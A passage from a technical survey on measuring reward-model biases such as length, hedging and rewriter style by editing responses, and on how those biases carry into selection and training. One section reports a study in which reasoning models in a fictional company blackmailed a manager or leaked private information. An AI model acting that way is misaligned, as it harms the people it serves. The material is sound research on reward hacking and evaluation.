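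The subtraction works only if the control has the same side effects as the target edit. If the paraphrases also drop a technical term, and this lowers their score by 0.3 points, their shift becomes −0.5 and the corrected effect shrinks to −0.2. If the hedged versions gain a useful caveat that the paraphrases lack, the estimate still includes the caveat's effect on the score. The method also assumes that side effects change the score by the same amount in hedged and plain text.

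Length is also hard to control for, because no edit can add 100 words and leave length unchanged. The closest control replaces 100 words with 100 others. It can show how changing that much text affects the score, but it can't correct for any facts the extra words add.

Rescoring the original is a useful minimal control. A reward model should give identical text the same score, but scores can shift slightly when texts are processed in different batches. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs with a different batch size, up to 4.3 per cent of the preferences changed in the stereotype test and between 2 and 20 per cent in the pronoun test. A hedging effect smaller than this noise is little evidence that hedging affects the score.

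### Checking each pair

Control edits correct averages, but experimenters can also check individual pairs to find edits that went wrong. In a fact-by-fact comparison, a person or a language model splits both versions into single claims and marks any that are missing, new or different. This shows how many claims changed as well as whether any did, which helps the experimenter estimate how much any remaining new facts add to the score shift.

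An entailment test uses a classifier to decide whether one text implies another. If padding changes only the length, the original and padded versions should imply each other. If only the padded version implies the other, the padding has added content. For hedging, the experimenter should remove the hedge before testing, because "I think the capital is Nouakchott" doesn't imply that the capital is Nouakchott. Comparing long answers sentence by sentence makes it easier to locate a failure.

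Where an answer key exists, the experimenter can recheck the final answer or run the code after every edit.

Blind human review can catch changes that nobody thought to test for. Reviewers see both versions in random order, without knowing which is the original or which feature the study concerns, and list every difference they notice. The sample has to be fairly large. JudgeBiasBench's reviewers found no failures among 16 length pairs, but a sample of that size would still show no failures one time in 20 if the true failure rate were 17 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 pairs without a failure.

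Language models can review far more pairs. Matera had one grade each rewritten presentation as adequate, uncertain or inadequate and kept only the adequate ones. The same model had written the edits, which Matera considers an advantage because both tasks then rely on the same understanding of the text. But a model that adds an unwanted caveat while editing may also fail to flag it when grading, so using a different model would be safer.

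Simple counts are cheaper still. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, present a way of training reward models that gives less weight to preference pairs whose score gap changes under superficial edits. Fixed rules make the edits, and an edit has to pass these checks:

| Type of response | Minimum token overlap with the original | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and safety | 0.55 | May change |
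| Mathematics | 0.85 | All must remain |
| Code | 0.75 | All must remain |

A length gate also allows shortening only when the chosen response is substantially longer than the rejected one. The stricter thresholds make sense because a small change can make an equation wrong. When Liu and colleagues added editing rules for mathematics and code to their general ones, the trained model's average on RM-Bench rose from 71.5 to 73.1 per cent, which is indirect evidence that edits should suit the type of response.

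Token overlap is a weak test of meaning. Adding "not" to a 50-word answer reverses a claim and keeps every original word, while a faithful paraphrase may fail the test. The threshold also limits the size of the edit. If overlap means the share of the original's tokens that survive, an edit that only deletes text can remove at most 45 per cent of a chat answer and 15 per cent of a mathematical solution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even edits passing the checks may change useful information. The checks are therefore best used as a first filter before comparing facts.

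### What discarding failed edits does

Every filter changes the population under study. JudgeBiasBench started with 500 pairs for length and kept 291. If a clean edit would have had a different effect on the discarded responses, the average effect for the rest doesn't describe the original set.

Suppose a dataset has 60 wordy answers and 40 dense ones. Extra length changes the score by −0.2 for wordy answers and +0.1 for dense ones, which gives an average of −0.08. Shortening without losing facts succeeds for 90 per cent of the wordy answers but only 30 per cent of the dense ones, leaving 54 and 12. Their average shift is

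$$\frac{54 \times (-0.2) + 12 \times 0.1}{66} \approx -0.15$$

The filter has nearly doubled the apparent aversion to length, even though every remaining edit is perfect.

Weighting can correct this by dividing each group's count by its pass rate, which turns 54 back into 60 and 12 back into 40 and restores the average of −0.08. The correction assumes that passing and failing answers in the same group would have similar score changes. It can't help with a group in which no edit passes. For instance, nobody can shorten "Nouakchott" without removing the answer, so the estimate has to exclude such responses.

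Counting failed edits as zero shifts is not a good substitute. DynaCF treats a response without a valid edit as having zero sensitivity, but only so that the response keeps its full weight in training. In a measurement, the same rule would average 34 invented zeros with the 66 real shifts, giving about −0.10. If every answer reacted the same way to length, the zeros would make the effect look a third smaller.

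## Edited text unlike the reward model's training data

An edit can keep every fact and still produce text that people and language models rarely write. For example, an answer that states three times in a row that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott is longer but makes no new claims. Its score reflects the strangeness of the repetition as well as the added length.

This happens because a reward model learns only from the responses in its training comparisons. Two reward models could fit those comparisons equally well and still give the repetitive answer very different scores, since nothing in training settled what its score should be. Text of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data is called off-distribution. If τ is the effect of the target feature in ordinary text and s is the effect of the strangeness that comes with the edit, the score shift is

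$$d = \tau + s$$

Testing more responses gives a more precise estimate of the sum but doesn't separate its parts.

Adding hedges can also produce text unlike what a reward model was trained on. One-line answers made up mostly of a hedge were presumably rare in the OpenAssistant reward model's training data, so the model's large penalty for hedging may have been partly a penalty for unfamiliar text.

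### Clumsy text and a rewriter's style

Editing by fixed rules often produces clumsy text, such as a hedge in front of a list of cleaning tips. A rewriting model's text is usually fluent, but it carries that model's style, including phrases and openings it uses often. Many preference datasets contain answers from language models, so this style may be common in the training data. If so, the reward model may have learned to score it high or low.

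Double rewriting can cancel the effect of a style that both versions share, but not the effect of clumsy padding, which appears only in the padded version. Correcting for that clumsiness would require an equally clumsy control edit.

### Changes that keep the meaning

The broadest evidence on rule-made changes comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. They applied 28 transformations to the RewardBench test set and measured how often ten leading models of December 2024 still preferred the better response. Most of the transformations were meant to preserve meaning, and the rest were meant to leave the better response better. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for four of the reward models:

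| Change | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | URM-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty padding | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 16 | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| Repeated translation into Spanish and back | 15 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Look-alike letters | 32 | 25 | 35 | 20 |

The padding consisted of phrases such as "and true is true", with five in each text. The look-alike letters came from other alphabets; for example, a Cyrillic "e" replaced a Latin one. Readers can't see that substitution, but with it these four models were only 53 to 63 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50.

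How odd a text looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects a reward model. The empty padding looks absurd, but nine of the ten models lost no more than 7 points on it, and the tenth gained 13. The four models in the table lost more points on the fluent paraphrases than on the padding.

These losses don't translate directly into bias in a paired-edit test. Wu and colleagues changed both responses, so a change that lowers both scores by 2 points doesn't affect the ranking or the accuracy. A paired edit compares an altered response with an unaltered one, so the full 2-point drop would count as an effect of the target feature. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the scores drastically but had little effect on accuracy.

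Other features of the design could exaggerate the losses in accuracy. Wu and colleagues usually altered the prompt as well, which may make either response harder to judge. The paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to preserve meaning, although they looked reasonable in small manual checks. Paraphrasing also means that both responses come from the same writer. If a reward model had been relying on differences in style to pick the better response, paraphrasing would remove that cue, and accuracy would fall even if the new text resembled the training data.

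Another of their tests shows that scores can depend closely on familiar formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95 to 73 per cent, while InternLM2-20B's hardly changed. If truncating a solution also removed the box, the score change could look like a strong length effect in one reward model but not in another.

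Training can reduce this sensitivity. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an added penalty on the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. On ordinary chat prompts, the average drop in accuracy across the transformations shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points, though accuracy on the unaltered responses also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent. The model also improved on transformations that were not paraphrases. Reward models can therefore differ widely in how they react to strange text, so testing an edit on one doesn't show that it is suitable for another.

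### Paraphrases in the worst case

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports how often a paraphrase can reverse a correct choice. The paraphrases were selected because they caused reversals, so the figures describe a worst case. They cover pairs from a set of conversations about harmful topics (Anthropic HH) and from TruthfulQA:

| Reward model | Choices reversed, Anthropic HH | Choices reversed, TruthfulQA |
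|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 60.0% |

Before paraphrasing, these models ranked only 14 to 28 per cent of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly. In many of those pairs, the two scores may have been so close that a small change could reverse the ranking.

Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. In one example, a response to someone who drinks to feel better begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". A reward model could reasonably score the original higher for its calmer tone.

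A reversed choice after a length edit is weak evidence about the effect of length unless the experimenter also knows how often ordinary paraphrases reverse choices. In JudgeBiasBench, length edits reversed 15.5 per cent of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct choices. On Anthropic HH, selected paraphrases that weren't meant to change length reversed 41.0 per cent of the same model's correct choices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the paraphrases were selected for causing errors and the length edits weren't.

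Like other off-target changes, rewording biases a paired-edit estimate only if it raises or lowers scores on average.

### Reward models react to particular writing styles

Such an average effect is plausible because reward models' scores vary with who seems to have written a text. Fein and colleagues found that the reward models they tested systematically gave higher or lower scores to responses that resembled the writing of particular language models. They also cite Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank a response slightly higher when it comes from a language model related to the one the reward model was built on.

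Even a weak correlation between scores and similarity to the rewriter's style could distort the measured effects. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and rewriting moves a response 1.5 standard deviations towards that style. If the relationship is linear and causal, the rewrite raises the score by 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the instruction was. That could hide a small penalty for hedging or make a small preference for length look large.

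Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. But they class sensitivity to style among the biases that are hard to reduce this way. An experimenter therefore does better to use the same writer throughout than to correct for differences in style afterwards. Fein and colleagues partly did so in their arithmetic test, where the same small Llama model wrote both the concise and the verbose solutions, but only the verbose ones had gone through a rewrite.

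### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

A feature that has an effect in natural text may also fail to have that effect in unnatural text. The best evidence comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which are language models that write out their thinking before they act. The researchers placed these models in a fictional company where they could blackmail a manager or expose private information. They then inserted a sentence into the written reasoning, such as one expressing doubt or an ethical concern, and let the model continue.

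Sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run all had effects near zero on how often the model went on to blackmail or expose someone. The researchers also used resampling, in which they had the model generate many possible next sentences at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior.

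The contrast is less sharp in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model did not react to 24.5 per cent of handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent of resampled ones. It substantially changed its plan after 64.7 per cent of handwritten sentences and 67.4 per cent of resampled ones. In mathematics problems the pattern reversed, and the model did not react to 9.2 per cent of handwritten sentences and 32.3 per cent of resampled ones. The resampled sentences may also have been more relevant. The resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to a specific idea, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could be inserted anywhere.

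This study concerns text generation. A reasoning model keeps writing after the insertion, so it can ignore an out-of-place sentence or argue against it, whereas a reward model only scores a finished text. The finding would apply to reward models only if they reacted differently to a hedge that suits its surroundings than to one with the same meaning that doesn't. That is possible, but these experiments don't test it.

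"Natural" would also need a different definition. Macar and colleagues count a sentence as natural if the model could plausibly have written it at that point. A reward model doesn't write text, so edited responses would have to be compared with the responses it was trained on or those it will score.

The unnatural sentences had too little effect on the reasoning models, but a clumsy hedge could have too large an effect on a reward model's score, because the model may penalize the clumsiness as well as the hedge. To test this, an experimenter could insert handwritten and resampled hedges of equal length and strength into the same answers and compare the score shifts.

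### How BiasReducer separates rewriting from the feature

*BiasReducer*, by Liu and colleagues, tries to separate the two inside the reward model. The method works on the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model's final layer computes the score. For each rewrite, it takes the difference

$$\delta = h(\text{edited}) - h(\text{original})$$

where h is the hidden state. This difference contains the effect of the intended feature along with everything else that rewriting changed.

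For verbosity and emoji, Liu and colleagues subtract the difference that a matched-control rewrite produces. For length, they use rewrites in both directions.

They then train an encoder, a small network that translates these differences into separate coordinates, one for each named feature and an extra one for changes common to all the rewrites. The extra coordinate is meant to capture the general effects of rewriting and keep them out of the length coordinate.

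Simple arithmetic on scores shows the idea. Suppose that lengthening an answer raises its score by 0.5 and shortening it by a similar amount raises its score by 0.1. If a is the effect common to both rewrites and f is the effect of length, then

$$a + f = 0.5, \qquad a - f = 0.1$$

so a is 0.3 and f is 0.2. Most of the gain from lengthening came from rewriting as such. Like double rewriting, the calculation fails if lengthening adds facts or shortening removes them.

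The extra coordinate has the same limit. It can capture polish that every rewrite adds, but new facts that only lengthening adds will tend to end up in the length coordinate. Liu and colleagues do check whether lengthening and shortening produce roughly equal and opposite changes.

Removing the extra coordinate from training made the method somewhat less effective on average. Correcting several features at once raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 8.3 points with the coordinate and 6.7 without it. The gains were 18.0 and 15.3 points on a set of unedited pairs, and 6.9 and 6.1 points on JudgeBiasBench. But one of the five reward models did better without the coordinate on all three tests.

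Liu and colleagues also compare how rewriting shifts the hidden state with how the hidden state differs naturally between responses. For length, they take pairs of unedited responses, subtract the shorter response's hidden state from the longer one's, and average the differences. If this average points in the same direction as the change produced by lengthening rewrites, the rewrites probably resemble natural variation in length.

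Agreement between the two directions is evidence that the score differences don't come from edited text being unlike the training data, because unedited responses contain no rewriting artifacts. It is weaker evidence that they don't come from content, because the two directions could agree simply because both include added facts.

BiasReducer derives its hedging coordinate only from differences in wording between unedited responses, so it avoids artificial hedges but can't separate a hedge from what usually accompanies it.

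### Testing whether edited text is unusual

The check that needs the least compute measures how likely the edited text is under a language model. The experimenter gives the model the prompt and the response, records the probability of each response token, and averages the logarithms. A much lower average for the edited version than for the original suggests that the edited text is clumsy. The check takes one pass per response, but the experimenter needs access to the model's token probabilities.

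An edit can make text stranger without lowering its average token likelihood. Repetition is easy to predict, so stating an answer three times can raise the average. An unusually high value should therefore count as a warning too. A short hedge barely changes the average of a long answer, so the experimenter should also check the likelihood of the tokens in and around the edit. Even a likely sentence isn't necessarily one that the model would have written. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that inserted sentences chosen with the help of token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones.

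To look for subtler differences, the experimenter can train a classifier to distinguish edited responses from natural ones and test it on new prompts. Accuracy near 50 per cent means that the classifier can't distinguish them. The natural responses must have the same range of lengths, or the same amount of hedging, as the edited ones. Otherwise the classifier can succeed by detecting the target feature.

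Training a classifier to tell edited text from the reward model's training data takes many labeled examples, and failure to detect a difference proves little. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes classifiers trained to recognize pairs with preference-reversing paraphrases from a reward model's internal activations. A classifier given the raw activations of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was right 50.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers first broke the activations down into separate features, accuracy rose to 94.6 per cent. It fell to 72.5 per cent on paraphrases by Claude, because the classifier had learned from paraphrases by GPT-4o. A classifier's result on one rewriter's text therefore may not hold for another's. Even when a classifier does detect a difference, that difference may not affect the score.

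Using several rewriters is a more direct test for the effect of style. If three models from different developers lengthen the same answers by the same amount and the score shifts agree, one model's style is unlikely to explain the shifts. Rewriting then costs three times as much, and someone has to check that the models followed the instruction in the same way. Language models may also share habits, so it is useful to add a small set of human edits, though these are slower and more expensive to produce.

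An experimenter can avoid edited text by using naturally occurring near-pairs, which are existing answers to the same prompt that are nearly identical except for the target feature. These are easier to find for hedging, where two answers may differ only in "will" and "may", than for length. Finding them may require searching a very large collection, and the pairs found won't be representative of all responses. For example, if writers hedged only when unsure, the hedging pairs will mostly concern doubtful claims.

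Less closely matched pairs are much easier to collect. Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,000 unedited pairs in which a person had preferred the shorter response, but the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. On average, their five reward models agreed with the person in only 32.8 per cent of the pairs.

Rewriting artifacts cannot explain that figure, but the content of the two responses is not held constant. Keeping only votes against the longer response also exaggerates the disagreement. Individual votes are noisy, so some of the votes kept went against a longer response that was better, and a reward model would be right to disagree with them.

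The remaining option is to have a language model write new responses under an instruction to be brief, detailed or cautious. The text is then natural for that model and resembles what a reward model will score if developers use the same language model in training. But the content also changes. For example, the cautious instruction that Hosking and colleagues used also produced many more refusals, so comparing those answers with ordinary ones would partly measure the effect of refusing.

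Discarding responses with changed claims limits the drift but can require many samples. If one sampled response in 20 keeps the same claims as the original, getting 500 usable pairs takes about 10,000 samples. The remaining pairs will also come mostly from questions with short, predictable answers.

For hedging, one compromise is to resample a single sentence. The experimenter keeps the answer up to a chosen point, samples the next sentence repeatedly until a sample makes the same claim with a hedge, and then adds back the rest of the original answer. If one sample in 50 qualifies, each pair takes about 50 short generations. This keeps most of the content fixed, but the restored text may no longer fit. For example, if the new sentence hedges a diagnosis and the restored text recommends treatment as if the diagnosis were certain, the edit has introduced an inconsistency that may lower the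 reward model's score.

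## Whether measured sensitivity predicts selection and training

A score shift on edited pairs may not predict which responses a reward model will select or what habits a language model will learn from it. For example, a reward model's heavy penalty for padding will have no effect on a language model that never pads its answers.

### From a score shift to a trained model's habits

In best-of-N selection, a preference for padding matters only if some of the N candidates are more padded than others. In reinforcement learning, the outcome also depends on the penalty for straying from the starting model. With the usual form of that penalty, training aims for the following probabilities, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

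$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, R is the score, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a language model writes each answer either plainly or with padding, and padding shifts the score by d. Training then multiplies the odds of padding by e^(d/β). If d and β are both 0.4, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72. A model that padded 1 per cent of its answers before training will pad 2.7 per cent afterwards, and one that padded 40 per cent will pad 64 per cent. Halving β raises the rates after training to 6.9 and 83 per cent.

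A paired edit estimates d, but not how often the starting model pads or how strong the penalty is. Real training runs also stop before they reach these probabilities.

### Removing a direction found in edited pairs

Researchers can check whether edits reveal anything about ordinary responses by using the edits to alter the reward model, then scoring ordinary responses again. Fein and colleagues do this with a linear probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks a feature. They record the activations at the last token for verbose and concise correct solutions to arithmetic problems, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is the probe p. They then remove the part of each response's activations h that lies along it:

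$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the verbose average minus the concise average is (3, 4), then p is (0.6, 0.8). A response with activations (2, 1) has p · h = 2, so removal leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). If the score is the first number plus half the second, removal lowers it from 2.5 to 0.5. A padded version with activations (2.6, 1.8) originally scores 3.5, one point more than the unpadded response, but removal also leaves it with (0.8, −0.6), so both then score 0.5.

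Removal can also weaken the reward for other things. If a useful fact adds (1, 0) to the activations, it raises the score by 1 point before removal but by only 0.4 afterward, because the fact moves the activations partly along p. If the verbose solutions also contain more facts than the concise ones, the probe will tend to include facts as well as length.

On the edited arithmetic pairs, removal had the intended effect. The accuracy of AllenAI's model rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent when the correct solution was verbose and hardly changed when it was concise. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose correct solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, because it could no longer get these pairs right by picking the longer solution.

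Fein and colleagues then applied the same probe to the ordinary responses in RewardBench 2 and measured the rank correlation between length and score:

| Reward model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |

All five correlations changed as the edits predicted. The correlation fell for DeBERTa, which had scored the lengthened solutions higher, and rose for the other four models, which had scored them lower. The rise was clearly larger than the sampling error only for AllenAI's model. A direction found in lengthened arithmetic solutions therefore also affects scores for ordinary answers on other subjects.

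This doesn't show that the edits isolated length, because long ordinary responses also tend to explain more. It's also unclear whether the AllenAI model improved, since its correlation moved further from zero and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent.

### Choosing among 64 responses

Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-64 selection, which is closer to how developers use reward models. For AlpacaEval's everyday requests, though, they built new probes from unedited text by sampling 64 responses to each of 293 prompts and contrasting the two longest with the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, removing these probes cut the average size of the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Removing a length direction can therefore work in selection, but this test doesn't show whether a direction taken from edits would have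 worked.

The correlations before any removal are more informative about the edits. The table sets them beside the effect of lengthening the correct arithmetic solution:

| Reward model | Change in accuracy from lengthening, in points | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
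| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −0.061 | +0.030 |

The edits rank the five reward models in the same order as the AlpacaEval correlations, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But the edits predict the wrong sign for all three Skywork models, which penalized the lengthened solutions but tended to score longer AlpacaEval responses higher. The order also doesn't hold on GSM8K, the source of the edited problems, where the four newer models have correlations close to zero. One likely reason is that few of the 64 ordinary attempts at a problem are nearly three times the usual length, so a penalty on such solutions rarely affects which attempt is chosen. Differences in content also affect the correlations.

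Removing a length direction made little difference to which arithmetic solutions the newer models selected. Average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. AllenAI's model lost 25 points on edited pairs, but this sensitivity did not lead to selection errors that removing the direction could fix.

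An earlier calibration method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward score across all AlpacaEval responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But after calibration, all four newer reward models still tended to score shorter answers higher among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the dataset-wide correlation was misleading. Paired edits avoid this problem because both versions answer the same prompt.

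### Removing the penalty on hedges

For hedging, Fein and colleagues built the probe from the hedged and plain versions of their template. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing the probe cut that loss to about zero.

The reward models also began to respond to hedges differently depending on the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one. After removal, it did so for 65.4 per cent of the questions it had ranked correctly and 33.7 per cent of those it had ranked wrongly. This suggests that the blanket penalty had masked some useful information about uncertainty, although sorting the questions this way could account for part of the gap.

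Those tests reuse the template, so testing the probe on naturally written doubt is more demanding. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing the probe's direction changed which response a reward model preferred. They had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. A direction built from one stock phrase therefore also affects how the model scores other expressions of doubt, at least modestly. The ratings don't show whether the doubt was justified, and average accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent.

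Removal can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues built separate probes for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. Fully removing what the probes detected raised the correlation between a model's preferred label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation intact.

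### Fine-tuning on edited pairs

Edited pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing preference pairs, had GPT-4o add a feature such as jargon to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response labeled as better. They fine-tuned their reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

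Most of that improvement came from vagueness and jargon. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points (95 per cent interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0). But the reward models chose the longer version in about 45 per cent of pairs instead of 60, closer to people's 34 per cent.

For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The reward models had already chosen the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, and every new training pair pushed them further in that direction. Training pairs that always put the feature in the worse response don't limit how strongly a reward model learns to penalise it. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead labels pairs that differ mainly in superficial features as ties, which should limit overcorrection if the rewrites are equally good.

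Bharadwaj and colleagues measured these improvements on edited pairs of the same kind, so their results don't show that the fine-tuning reduced bias on ordinary text. Their only test on ordinary responses was RewardBench, where average scores hardly changed, which suggests the training did little harm to general accuracy. A similar fine-tuning method from He and colleagues adds a check that the chosen response is still better after the rewrite. One of their two bias tests, JudgeBiasBench, also consists of edited pairs.

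### Training language models on the original and edited scores

The most direct evidence comes from training a language model on a reward model's scores before and after a repair. Liu and colleagues did this with BiasReducer, using the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Language model | Training | Average words | Quality |
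|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 4.24 |
| | Original reward | 331 | 4.29 |
| | Edited reward | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 301 | 3.85 |
| | Original reward | 318 | 4.02 |
| | Edited reward | 291 | 4.01 |

The original reward lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers by 57 words, and the edited reward lengthened them by 11. Quality was no worse with the edited reward, so the original had apparently been rewarding words that added little.

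It is less clear how much the edited pairs contributed. BiasReducer can combine corrections for up to four features, so a correction aimed at formatting or sycophancy may have shortened the answers too. Its length coordinate also uses both rewrites and natural differences in word count. When Liu and colleagues left out the natural differences for all features, the correlation between the coordinates and the features they should track fell from 0.55 to 0.17. This version still raised accuracy by 13.7 points on their unedited pairs where people had preferred the shorter response, compared with 18.0 for the full method, so the rewrites evidently helped by themselves.

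A preference for length also carried over into training in a commercial system. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, trained a model to suggest follow-up edits to people creating images with a chatbot. Their reward model, trained on users' clicks, preferred longer and more elaborate phrasing. Training on its scores made the suggestions longer and more repetitive, even though a separate reward penalized suggestions that exceeded a length budget. Measured redundancy rose from 17.2 to 28.1 per cent. The suggestions changed in the direction the reward model's preference predicted, but they were short and scored by a single reward model.

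The evidence on hedging is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, whose accuracy had fallen by 27 points when Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer. After 600 training steps, the language model's stated confidence was still at its starting level, although a penalty that large might be expected to raise it. Perhaps few of its answers contained a hedge that training could remove, or perhaps its stated confidence did not track its use of hedges.

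By contrast, Leng and colleagues reduced a language model's overconfidence by correcting its reward model. This may have worked because some of their training prompts asked for a confidence rating.

### Repairs that move the bias elsewhere

A repair can succeed on the feature it targets and still make the language model worse. In further training runs, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the score:

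$$\tilde R = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change.

A paired-edit test of length would not have revealed this problem, because it would have shown the penalty lowering each padded version's score by exactly the intended amount. The problem may have arisen because leaving out a hedge is an easy way to save tokens and this reward model already favored unhedged answers.

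Length can also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle encourage sycophancy. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs.

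Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can rule out such side effects, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the set. They keep the reward model, the repair and the test set the same and vary only the starting language model. The test scores are then identical, but training can produce a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a harmful new bias or an overcorrection. A fixed set of edited pairs has the same limitation. The proof doesn't show how often each outcome occurs, so a test on edited pairs may still be a useful warning.

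To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to look at what the language model writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without causing another.

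To measure how well paired edits predict training, researchers would need to train the same language model with many reward models and compare each reward model's score shift with the resulting change in length or hedging. BiasReducer's training runs and those of Lamparth and colleagues each used one reward model, which is too few to estimate a relationship. Five would barely be enough, because a rank correlation across five reward models must be perfect to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. Researchers would also need to divide each score shift by β and count how often the starting model already pads or hedges, since the same shift can have a large effect on one language model and almost none on another.
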